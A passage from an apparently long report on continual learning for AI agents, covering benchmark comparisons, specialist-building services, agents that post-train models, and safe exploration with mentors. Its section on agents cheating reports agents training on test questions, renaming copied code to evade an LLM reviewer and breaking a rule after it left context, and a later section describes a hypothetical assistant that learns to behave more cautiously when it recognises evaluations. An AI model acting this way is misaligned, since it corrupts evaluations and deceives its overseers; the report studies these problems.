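Since each of these papers uses its own tests, their gains are hard to compare. A study from July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), puts eight methods through the same stages. In the main experiments, all start from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, with its reasoning mode off. After each stage, the researchers test the system on every stage, including those still to come. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the score on stage $j$ after training on stage $i$, with $i=0$ for the untrained model. For $K$ stages, backward transfer (BWT) and forward transfer (FWT) are:

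$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(R_{K,k}-R_{k,k}),\qquad \mathrm{FWT}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(R_{k-1,k}-R_{0,k})$$

If the office agent scores 90% on the popular package after training on it, and that score falls to 82% after later training on the old program, its backward transfer is −8 points. If training on the popular package alone had raised its score on the old program from 40% to 50%, its forward transfer would be +10 points.

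| Family | Methods | What carries over to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GEPA, ACE | The evolved prompt or playbook |
| Supervised fine-tuning | SFT, SDFT | All the weights |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | All the weights |
| Compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A small trained memory, or nothing between inputs |

SFT fine-tunes the model on correct answers. SDFT also pulls the model towards its previous version's answers, which should limit forgetting. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that did better than the group's average. SDPO trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones. Cartridges condenses a body of text into a short block of trained memory, and In-place TTT makes temporary weight changes for each input.

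The first sequence covers software tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA very quickly improved by almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern less severely. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting level. The compression methods' scores were mostly flat. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) also tested GEPA and GRPO on a sequence of tool use, finance and biology. After the last stage, GEPA scored +4.6 on the paper's measure of new learning and −11.8 on its measure of stability, compared with +20.6 and −8.3 for GRPO.

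ACE and GEPA leave the model's weights unchanged, but revising the prompt for a new task can still make the model worse at earlier ones. The model uses the revised prompt on every task, and nothing penalises the optimiser for dropping an instruction that only an earlier task needed.

The second test used facts that changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and facts that stayed the same. In the main results, SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers coined the term "catastrophic memorizing" for the failure to update some beliefs without changing others. GEPA learned the most new facts but also lost some old ones. GRPO did best overall, with an average gain of 1.6 points.

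These results are fragile. Each stage had only 50 test questions of each kind, so a change of six points could easily be chance. More seriously, SDFT and SDPO no longer caused a loss of stable facts when the researchers repeated the test, leaving out edits that were mere reformatting and giving credit for partly correct answers. In this cleaner test, SFT and SDFT neither taught the model the new facts nor damaged the old ones. Only SDPO and GRPO led to noticeable learning, with scores of about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. This supports the conclusion that reinforcement learning was better at updating facts, but hardly supports the one about corrupted beliefs.

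In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while that of GEPA, ACE and GRPO fell. The 62% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 50 reports from 2020, the one future year left after training on 2019. Coin flips would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

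In the last test, which is closest to the office agent's work, an agent carries out chains of steps in a web application such as Gmail, where each step depends on the result of the previous one. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised that of the 8-billion-weight model from zero to 40.0%. On ten-step chains, the fine-tuned model's success rate was only 6.7%. The two methods ran on different models, so their gains aren't directly comparable, but the playbook needed far fewer examples. It came from about 25 to 30 chains of the agent's own experience, while the fine-tuning for three-step chains used 1,360 successful runs by a stronger model.

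Each training stage took at most an hour on eight high-end processors. The study's conclusion that no method suits every kind of change is well supported. It also concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of its settings, but this may depend on the model. Using a long prompt well is a skill, and a small model with its reasoning off is probably worse at it than the models people now use as agents.

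### Dividing the work between prompts and weights

A system may not have to choose between changing its prompts and changing its weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) describes Fast-Slow Training, a method that alternates between the two. GEPA first evolves a set of prompts for the current model, then reinforcement learning updates the weights for a few steps while the model uses those prompts. The prompts can hold details of the task, so the weights don't have to change as much.

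On three kinds of task (mathematics, predicting the output of code, and checking facts across several documents), this method reached the best score of reinforcement learning alone in between a third and about 70% of the training steps. The step counts don't include the work of evolving the prompts. At equal scores, the trained model had also drifted up to 70% less from the original, measured by KL divergence.

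How much the trained weights and the evolved prompts each contribute depends on the task. On fact-checking, the weights alone scored 11.6% and the prompts alone 10.6%, but together they scored 21.2%. In mathematics, nearly all of the improvement from 20.0% to 47.2% came from the weights.

A model can lose its ability to learn new tasks even if it remembers the old ones. When a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics was then trained on fact-checking, its score fell to around 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. A model that had gone through Fast-Slow Training learned fact-checking about as well as a fresh one. In a run that changed task every 200 steps, reinforcement learning alone raised the second task's score only from 18.5% to 21.1%, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8%. For the office agent, this would mean that training on one accounting program could make the next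 one harder to learn, even if the agent forgot nothing. The loss isn't inevitable, since GRPO still learned its third task well in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*.

Tiwari and colleagues ran most of these experiments on the same 8-billion-weight model as the July study, and a developer directed the whole process. Fast-Slow Training improves how a model is retrained between jobs, but it does not yet let an agent learn during a job.

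### Do the weights have to keep changing?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think that learning should never stop. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode about their new company, Oak Lab, they put forward the "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and the agent has to keep updating it. The hypothesis is plausible for an office, where suppliers, prices and colleagues' habits change every month and no training set contains them.

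The hypothesis doesn't imply that the *weights* have to change, because a file of notes is also an approximation that an agent can update. That conclusion requires the further premise that the changes are too numerous, or too entangled with everything else, to fit into notes. Byrnes's argument about concepts that build on concepts would establish this premise, but the argument is disputed.

Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", which conflicts with the approach of SEAL and Doc-to-LoRA, as both rely on training text written by models. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few little-used units in a network. The algorithm was designed to preserve the ability to learn new things, so using it to cure forgetting would go beyond its original purpose.

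The "continual learning overhang" argument supports a more optimistic view of language models than that of Sutton, who thinks they represent about a quarter of intelligence. On this view, current models already have two kinds of memory far beyond a person's: the knowledge in their weights, and a context window that can hold hundreds of pages. They lack a way to move what is in the context window into the weights. If a fairly simple method made this possible, their existing abilities would suddenly be worth much more, and progress could jump instead of continuing gradually.

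Doc-to-LoRA is some evidence that such a path can take little compute, at least for facts. But the argument also depends on weight changes letting a model form abstractions it didn't have before, and none of these methods has been shown to do this. One objection is that books and web pages mostly show finished knowledge, and seldom a learner who fails, gets feedback and improves, so a network trained on them may never learn to use its changeable weights well. Another objection is cost. A company saves money by serving many users at once with the same weights, and it would lose much of that saving if every user had a separate set, though small adapters would reduce this problem.

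Others see little need for a new method. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that models could transform the world without continual learning.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The research published by November 2026 gives that forecast little support. The July study found no method that coped with every kind of change, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), an August survey, still describes large gaps, and the adapters for very large models have not yet been shown to work on real tasks. Companies don't publish everything they have, and Douglas didn't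 say what would count as satisfying, so he could still claim to be right if notes and long context windows count. The forecast looks wrong by Liu's standard, which requires a system to gather its own training data, work out what problem it faces and keep its old skills.

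## Building a specialist system for each new task

Retraining a model for a new task is risky because its other tasks depend on the same weights. A developer can avoid this risk by building a separate system for the new task. People do most of that work today, but Drexler proposed that AI systems could take it over. His proposal is built from services, which are AI systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text, with bounded resources. Some services would develop others, and he argued that the whole collection, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), would then have general intelligence.

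### One request, step by step

Suppose the firm sends its forty invoices to such a collection, and no service in it has used the old accounting program. The steps below follow Drexler's account of development, with the accounting details added as an illustration.

1. *Matching.* The system compares the request with descriptions of the existing services and finds none close enough.
2. *Specifying.* A service asks the bookkeeper what she wants and what the new agent must never do. They settle on forty posted entries and no payments. A model that predicts what people disapprove of suggests further limits, such as leaving last year's books alone.
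3. *Gathering data.* Another service records the bookkeeper at work and collects results from practice on a copy of the books.
4. *Building.* A development service fine-tunes the closest existing agent, or combines a service that reads invoices with one that operates old software. If neither works, a slower service searches through network designs, training methods and data.
5. *Testing.* Separate services check the new agent on invoices it hasn't seen and try to make it fail.
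6. *Releasing.* The firm uses the agent, and its mistakes become data for the next version.

Matching can work by geometry. A network turns each task and each service into a list of numbers, and the system looks for the service whose list $k$ points in nearly the same direction as the request's list $q$:

$$\text{similarity}(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

Suppose three numbers record how much a task involves bookkeeping, old desktop software and translation. The request, for bookkeeping in old desktop software, is (1, 1, 0). The agent for the popular accounting package is (1, 0, 0), and a translation service is (0, 0, 1). Their similarities to the request are 0.71 and 0. If the system requires at least 0.9, neither qualifies, but the accounting agent is the best starting point for fine-tuning. Real systems describe each task with tens to thousands of numbers. Drexler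 cites an algorithm that finds the 100 nearest of more than ten million entries in milliseconds.

The descriptions can leave out differences that matter. If they record only that both programs handle invoices, the similarity is 1, and the system gives the job to an agent that has never had to close the day. A collection of specialists therefore has the same trouble with nearly familiar tasks as a single agent does. It has to notice that a skill is missing before that skill can be added.

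### Why the whole could be general

Drexler argues that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and that developing a capability means building a system that has it. The system that does the building need not change. A collection of systems that can build a service for any task can therefore eventually do any task, even though each system does only a few.

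He pictures the services as tiles on a map of possible tasks, where a gap is a task that no service covers. A system that trains new services is a very large tile that is slow and costly to use the first time. Behind it are even larger and slower tiles, which represent systems that do AI research. The size of any one tile doesn't limit how much of the map the tiles cover together. Similarly, an engineering firm can do things that no single employee could.

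In this report's terms, the collection as a whole is learning on demand. The agent that enters the invoices needn't learn anything, and the service is ready for the next request involving the same program. But something still has to adapt in order to recognise an unfamiliar request, work out what would count as success and decide which data would help. Drexler's best reply is that development consists of recurring subtasks, such as choosing a network design, so the builder can follow a familiar routine even when the product is new. This is persuasive for building the system but much less so for specifying the task. He also expected fundamental innovations, and the choice of which designs to search through, to depend on human insight for some time.

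### Tasks that do not divide neatly

In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo accepts part of this view. He expects specialised services to replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before a single system can do nearly everything. His doubts are about what happens when the services have to work together.

He argues that many tasks don't split into separable parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on broad background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay without passing nearly everything between them. He doesn't object to modules as such. A network can learn its own division of labour in training, but he expects a division that people can specify or understand to perform worse.

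People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it would be cheaper to put those faculties in one system, and cheaper still if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Such a system would have a general ability to adapt, making the separate specialists redundant. Ngo adds that combining modules for an arbitrary new task requires a broad understanding of the world, so the service that coordinates the others may have to be general. He guesses that Drexler would answer that the coordinator could also be built from bounded services, in which case the dispute again depends on how well tasks can be divided.

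Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report, mostly sides with Ngo. He agrees that collections of services will come first, because structured approaches tend to work sooner and with less computing power. But he thinks that in deep learning, training one system on the whole job has repeatedly worked better, as in computer vision and language. He expects a single general agent to outperform these collections at most tasks once somebody can build one.

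### Jobs that nobody can replay

Some jobs, such as the sceptics' example of running a company, provide too little data to train a specialist system. Reinforcement learning can need billions of training steps even for much simpler tasks. The sceptics don't rule out a specialist system that could run a company, but they expect systems that reuse skills from data-rich tasks to do it first.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that to get the data they need, developers must be able to run many attempts from the same starting point, as well as check the results by computer. They can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and see which changes work, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout, and building faithful copies of common applications takes a lot of work. He thinks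 this is an underrated reason why models were improving more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though the results of both are easy to check.

Replays help because they isolate the effect of a choice. Suppose one way of opening a case raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Detecting this reliably takes roughly 400 attempts with each opening. A developer with a perfect simulator could run all 800 in an afternoon. A law firm with 20 comparable cases a year would need 40 years, during which the law and the judges would change. Politics and building a business have the same problem, and each result often takes months or years to arrive.

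The old accounting program is much better suited to building a specialist. It runs on the firm's own computer, so a developer can copy it together with the books, let an agent try an entry, and restore the copy afterwards. Patel's argument is therefore compatible with building specialists for much office work, though it casts doubt on specialists in law, politics or running the office.

He also describes the opposing bet, which he attributes to the leading AI companies. They expect a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments to learn how to make progress on long, unclear tasks in general. Inefficient learning during training would then matter little, because the company trains the model once and uses it in billions of sessions. The speed of learning within a session would matter much more, and perhaps a context window could eventually hold the six months of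 experience that a new employee needs.

Patel leaves open whether practice on replayable tasks prepares a model for tasks that happen only once, but he doubts it. He cites Dario Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when used on long ones. If skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, Patel asks, why would they carry over from office exercises to founding a company? This is weak evidence, as he partly admits, because handling a longer text is a different problem from transferring a skill. GPT-6 Astra's results on unseen games are somewhat better evidence that skills do transfer, but a company can replay games of that kind as often as it likes in training, so the results don't show whether skills transfer to one-time tasks either.

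### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think generality is the wrong goal. They argue that humans seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen is brilliant at chess compared with other people, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They propose aiming for systems that can adapt to outdo humans at any human task and also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills.

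Supporters of specialist systems give several reasons to expect them to outperform general ones. A system with limited resources can do more on one task if it doesn't have to use them on others. Training a network on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for its capacity. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded with a design and training aimed at that one problem. Supporters also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

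The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than Goldfeder and colleagues draw from it, because it treats all possible problems alike, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas the jobs people care about have a lot in common. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. The argument from limited resources also assumes that the specialist and the generalist have the same budget, which is often false when one general model serves millions of customers.

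Whatever does the adapting in this proposal must also have a very wide range. Goldfeder and colleagues want a process that quickly produces specialised products for almost any useful task, which is close to Drexler's position. AlphaFold shows what a specialist can do, but human researchers chose the problem, the data and the design. If systems are judged by how fast they adapt, it matters whether the machine or its developers did the adapting. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun (also one of Goldfeder's co-authors) and Jitendra Malik argued in March 2026 that human teams now do the learning for AI systems. A service that develops services would have to take over that work.

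### Agents that train models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of post-training AI agents can do alone. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent receives a small model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, a test on which to raise its score, internet access and ten hours on one high-end processor. It gets no training data, starter code or advice on method. It may not train on the test questions or hand in a different model. Pairing each of four models with each of seven tests gives 28 separate jobs.

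In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a raw Gemma model to write short Python functions. Opus found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. After almost six hours, training hit a time limit 38% of the way through. Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples, completed the training and replaced a missing file, and the model scored 28.7%. Opus used the remaining time to train on 30,000 examples, which brought the score to 37.3%, from a starting score of zero. The calls to Opus cost $4.62, and renting the processor would have cost up to $30.

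The best agent overall was Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives average scores, in per cent, over the four small models. The official versions are the ones the models' developers trained and released.

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
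| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Much of the rise in the average score, from 7.5% to 23.2%, came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Untrained models score below random guessing on the science questions because they get the format wrong, and even the trained ones only reach the 25% that guessing would give. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach around 30% fairly easily by such means.

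The second column is a harder comparison. Putting a few examples in the prompt, in a plainer format, raised the average to 18.1% without any training. Opus 4.6 scored 5.1 points higher, but its success at calling functions alone is worth about 5.5 points under the benchmark's weighting. On the other six tests combined, ten hours of training did no better than a few examples. At least with the agents of early 2026, in-context learning would have worked as well as a newly trained specialist for many new tasks.

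Agents sometimes beat the human teams. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one Gemma model to 89% on a test of function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version, and an agent brought another small model to 91%, compared with 84%. These wins are weaker evidence of the agents' ability because Google's team wanted a model that could also chat, reason and write, while the agent trained for one test. But the official teams also had broader goals in most of the comparisons that the agents lost. The agents had ten hours on one processor, whereas official post-training takes thousands of processor hours. The narrow wins are the relevant ones for Drexler's purpose, since a specialist doesn't have to do anything else.

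People had also completed several of Ngo's steps before the benchmark was run. They had noticed the gap, specified the task and written a reliable test. For the bookkeeper's request, nobody has done any of this. The models that built the specialists were general-purpose, which fits Ngo's view that whatever develops and coordinates specialists has to be general itself.

### When the builder cheats

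Testing was a weak point because agents sometimes broke the rules. A separate language model reviewed their code, and any run it flagged for a violation got the untrained model's score. It flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs, mostly for using programming questions from the test. In one run, Opus renamed copied functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 submitted an official model after its own training had produced garbage. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a run that it wasn't allowed to generate training text with another company model, then did so about four and a half hours later. By then the rule had probably dropped out of its context window.

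That agent's 89% on calling functions also deserves some suspicion, because the agent often trained on the answers to the same test, which the test's developers had published in a file labelled as training data. The winning run passed the review, but Rank and colleagues say that the reviewer can wrongly pass or wrongly flag a run.

They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since the top scorer was the worst offender. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, had no violations, so this pattern may not hold. Either way, a firm shouldn't let the system that builds its accounting agent also decide whether the agent works. Drexler's plan includes rival services and independent critics to do this checking, though they help only if they catch what the builder hides.

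### Later scores

Agents have improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9% on the original benchmark, less than half of Opus 4.6's score about six months later. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the four small models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised that model's average from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing about 79% of the gap to the official version's 44.8%. Opus 4.6 had closed 36% of the gap across all four models. These percentages are only roughly comparable because Qwen3-4B may be easier to train than the others. The newer results also don't include a comparison with putting examples in the prompt.

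The new agents are also erratic. On function calling, the model trained by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5%, while those trained by Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored 47% and zero. On health advice, however, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 both trained models that beat the official model. A firm could try several agents and keep the best result, provided it had a good test.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes attempts to make the process more dependable. One system keeps a tree of alternative ways to prepare the data and a record of what worked. Another separates planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging into explicit stages, much as Drexler would. RSI-Dojo itself generates post-training jobs for agents to practise on, so that a model can learn to do this work with less scaffolding. These jobs suit Patel's criterion well, because a computer can restart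 from the same untrained model as often as necessary. They give an agent much less practice at finding out what a bookkeeper wants, or at getting data from a business that keeps changing.

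## The costs of learning in time, data and mistakes

Building a new specialist, retraining a model and letting an agent practise on the job all take time, use data or involve mistakes before they bring any benefit. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on how often the task will recur.

Suppose a general system does an unfamiliar job correctly 70% of the time at the first encounter, and a system trained for that job does it correctly 95% of the time. Each failure costs 100. The general system then loses an average of 30 per job and the trained one loses 5, so training saves 25 per job. But the training takes 40 failed trials, which cost 4,000, and a delay that costs the firm another 1,000. With $m$ failed trials, a cost $c$ per failure, a delay worth $D$, and success rates $p_L$ after learning and $p_G$ without it, learning breaks even after $n^*$ uses:

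$$n^*=\frac{mc+D}{c\,(p_L-p_G)}=\frac{40\times 100+1{,}000}{100\times(0.95-0.70)}=200$$

The firm's forty invoices would recover only 1,000 of the 5,000. If forty arrive every month, training pays for itself after five months, provided the firm keeps the program that long. With a better general system, training takes more uses to break even. If that system succeeds 90% of the time, training saves only 5 per job and breaks even after 1,000 uses.

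For a job that comes up once, the firm would spend 5,000 to save 25. Higher stakes don't change this if a failed trial costs as much as a real failure, because 40 failures always cost more than a quarter of one. Learning for a one-off job makes sense only when failed trials cost much less than real failures. If practice costs nothing and only the delay of 1,000 remains, learning is worthwhile if a real failure would cost more than 4,000. The case against learning for one-off jobs is much weaker for reading a manual or other documents than for trial and error or retraining, because reading involves few failed trials or none.

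### Mistakes that nobody can undo

So far every failure is something the firm can pay for and forget. Now let each trial carry a 1% chance of irreversible harm, such as a large payment that nobody can recover. The chance that 40 independent trials include at least one such harm is:

$$1-(1-0.01)^{40}\approx 0.33$$

To keep the total risk over 40 trials at 1%, each trial could carry a risk of only about one in 4,000. At a risk of 1% per trial, an agent that needed five trials instead of 40 would run a total risk of about 5%, so sample efficiency makes learning safer as well as reducing the time and data it takes.

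Skipping the training can be more dangerous over a long enough period. If a failure on a real job is as dangerous as a failed trial, the risk of irreversible harm on each job is 0.3% for the general system and 0.05% for the trained one. Including its training, the trained system's total risk is higher for roughly the first 160 jobs and lower after that, though a firm could still lose its savings during the trials.

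Researchers who study learning measure its cost as regret, which is the shortfall against the best policy, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. If the best policy would earn $r_t^*$ at step $t$ and the learner earns $r_t$, regret after $T$ steps is:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

If the trained system is the best policy available, the general system's regret grows by 25 with every job. The learner's regret stays at the 5,000 it spent on learning, so its average regret per job shrinks towards zero. Theorists call an algorithm with this property a no-regret algorithm.

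The name "no-regret learning" is misleading when mistakes can be permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most algorithms with no-regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour. These guarantees assume that actions do no lasting damage, or that somebody resets the learner from time to time.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner cannot tell which is which before choosing, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result. In the office, this might be two unlabelled buttons, one that automates all future invoices and one that destroys the accounting records.

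Measuring a learner's regret only against what is still possible from its current position leaves out the lasting harm of its earlier mistakes. An agent that has destroyed the books then has no further regret, because nothing it does makes any difference.

### Exploring enough to become optimal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this lenient standard is dangerous. They study asymptotically optimal agents, which must eventually do as well as is possible from wherever they are. They must do so in every computable environment, meaning any whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

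Their theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven": no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever. Given this, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. (They say "incapacitated" because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way to destroy itself, so losing every such opportunity implies a large loss of ability.) The argument goes roughly like this:

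1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action 50 times and then never again.
2. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which the 51st attempt would bring maximum reward forever.
3. An agent that never makes the 51st attempt stays well below the optimum in that environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep trying everything.
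4. If one of the things it tries has at least a chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying it each time, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls towards zero.

If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of being destroyed reaches 95% after 300 attempts. A weaker kind of optimality, which counts only average performance over time, leads to nearly the same conclusion.

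The theorem covers agents that run forever and can't rule out any computable environment in advance, so it does not imply that an office agent that practises 40 times and then stops will be ruined. It does show that nobody can promise both safety and eventual perfection in every possible world. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs, may decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk. They consider this reasonable, but it means that AIXI may never find the best policy.

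A child who wonders whether he could fly by jumping from high enough can't settle the question without jumping, but he can still judge it unlikely. A general ability to adapt brings this kind of knowledge to a new task, which lets an agent dismiss some actions without trying them.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can also avoid dangerous experiments by deferring to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent, Mentee, that hands control to a mentor whenever it would otherwise explore. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over falls to zero. The mentor need not be an expert, but the agent's owner must trust them not to cause the harm that the agent's own experiments might. Mentee maintains beliefs about every computable environment, so any real version could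 only approximate it.

Plaut and colleagues avoid that requirement. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance that the agent gets through step $t$ without a catastrophe, and $\mu_t^m$ the mentor's chance in the same situation. They define regret as the difference between the two overall chances of survival:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^m-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

If the bookkeeper never causes a catastrophe and the agent is 99.9% safe at each step, the regret is about 0.04 after 40 steps and 0.63 after 1,000. A small constant risk per step is therefore not good enough, and the agent has to become safer over time.

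Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor at a rate that falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where advice about one section doesn't help the agent in the next. An agent that asks too rarely therefore has to guess in most of them.

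The positive result needs two more assumptions. The first, called local generalisation, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation. The second is that the mentor's policy is simple enough for a learner to pick up if mistakes were harmless. For some kinds of policy, an opponent must also not be able to choose the situations too precisely. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and normally follows one of them. It asks for help when the situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action that policy proposes. With enough time, both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero.

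An agent may take a very long time to become self-sufficient. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the guaranteed upper limit on the questions it asks in $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is about 100,000 questions in a million steps when $n=1$, and about 720,000 when $n=10$. A real agent might need far fewer, but on these figures the bookkeeper would hardly notice that the agent was becoming self-sufficient.

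Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn high rewards, in settings where their actions permanently affect what happens next. The agent starts with no prior knowledge and is never reset, but it eventually does nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

These theorems show that an agent can be guaranteed to avoid disaster only if it can recover from its mistakes, knows enough from the start, or can ask somebody for help. They don't show that an agent without help will cause a disaster. General adaptive capacity excludes outside help by definition, so where mistakes are permanent, the safety of an agent that relies on it has to come from prior knowledge. A language model's prior knowledge may be quite good, since its training data includes a great deal about mistakes such as paying the wrong supplier, but nobody has proved that it is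 good enough. An agent that adapts by itself in most situations and asks before any irreversible step would probably do a job better than one that never asks.

Knowing when to ask is also difficult, because the agent may see no reason to ask when a program is nearly familiar. If the agent judges similarity by the screens alone, local generalisation can fail, and then the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

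### Moving mistakes into a simulator

When a system practices on a copy, its mistakes do no harm. If the copy of the books has no connection to the bank, the 40 failed trials use little more than computing time, and none of them can send a payment. That leaves only the delay of 1,000 in the original calculation, so the break-even point falls from 200 uses to 40. Cohen and colleagues list simulated exploration, as for self-driving cars, among the standard approaches to safe exploration. The damaged six-legged robot also relied on simulation, because a simulated search had prepared its repertoire of gaits before it took a step.

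A copy of a system used for training contains only what its builder thought to include. It may show whether the ledger total changes, but not how a supplier reacts to a duplicate payment. Suppose 2% of real invoices involve something missing from the copy, and the trained agent gets only half of those right. Its overall success rate falls from 95% to about 94%, which a tester could easily overlook. But the additional errors all occur in cases the agent never practised, and these may be the expensive ones.

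Plaut and his co-workers accept in both papers that developers could train an agent entirely in a laboratory, where every mistake is recoverable. They object that a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations in use, and that machine-learning models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. They do not test this argument. It is most persuasive for tasks that nobody anticipated, because nobody will have built a simulator for them and, judging by Patel's argument about replays, nobody could build one for some jobs. It is much weaker for the old accounting program, which a developer can copy in an afternoon.

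Training in a simulator can also make an agent careless about mistakes. If the books can easily be restored after an error, the agent has no reason to hesitate before making a payment. The developer can heavily penalize simulated payments that go astray, but only for the kinds of harm they anticipate.

### When the tested system is no longer the system in use

Some problems with learning appear only when it seems to have succeeded, and outdated safety evaluations are one of them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers currently train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. The evaluation stays informative because users receive the same weights that the evaluators tested. If the weights change with every conversation, the evaluation results soon no longer describe the model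 in use.

The article's main example is an invented coding assistant that learns from legitimate security researchers and becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities, although nobody intended this. Users who object to its refusals often turn out to have good reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise evaluations by their style and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the article says that continual learning at scale has not yet arrived in leading models.

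It suggests four remedies, none of them fully developed: limiting how far a model may drift before a new evaluation, logging what the model has learned, using separate components for safety and for learning, and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan makes the related point that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single, static base model.

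The worry is that safety training and skills share the same weights, so ordinary catastrophic forgetting could cause a model to stop refusing fraudulent payments as well as to forget how to use the popular accounting package. Experiments with narrow fine-tuning have also found a stranger effect.

### Narrow training with broad effects

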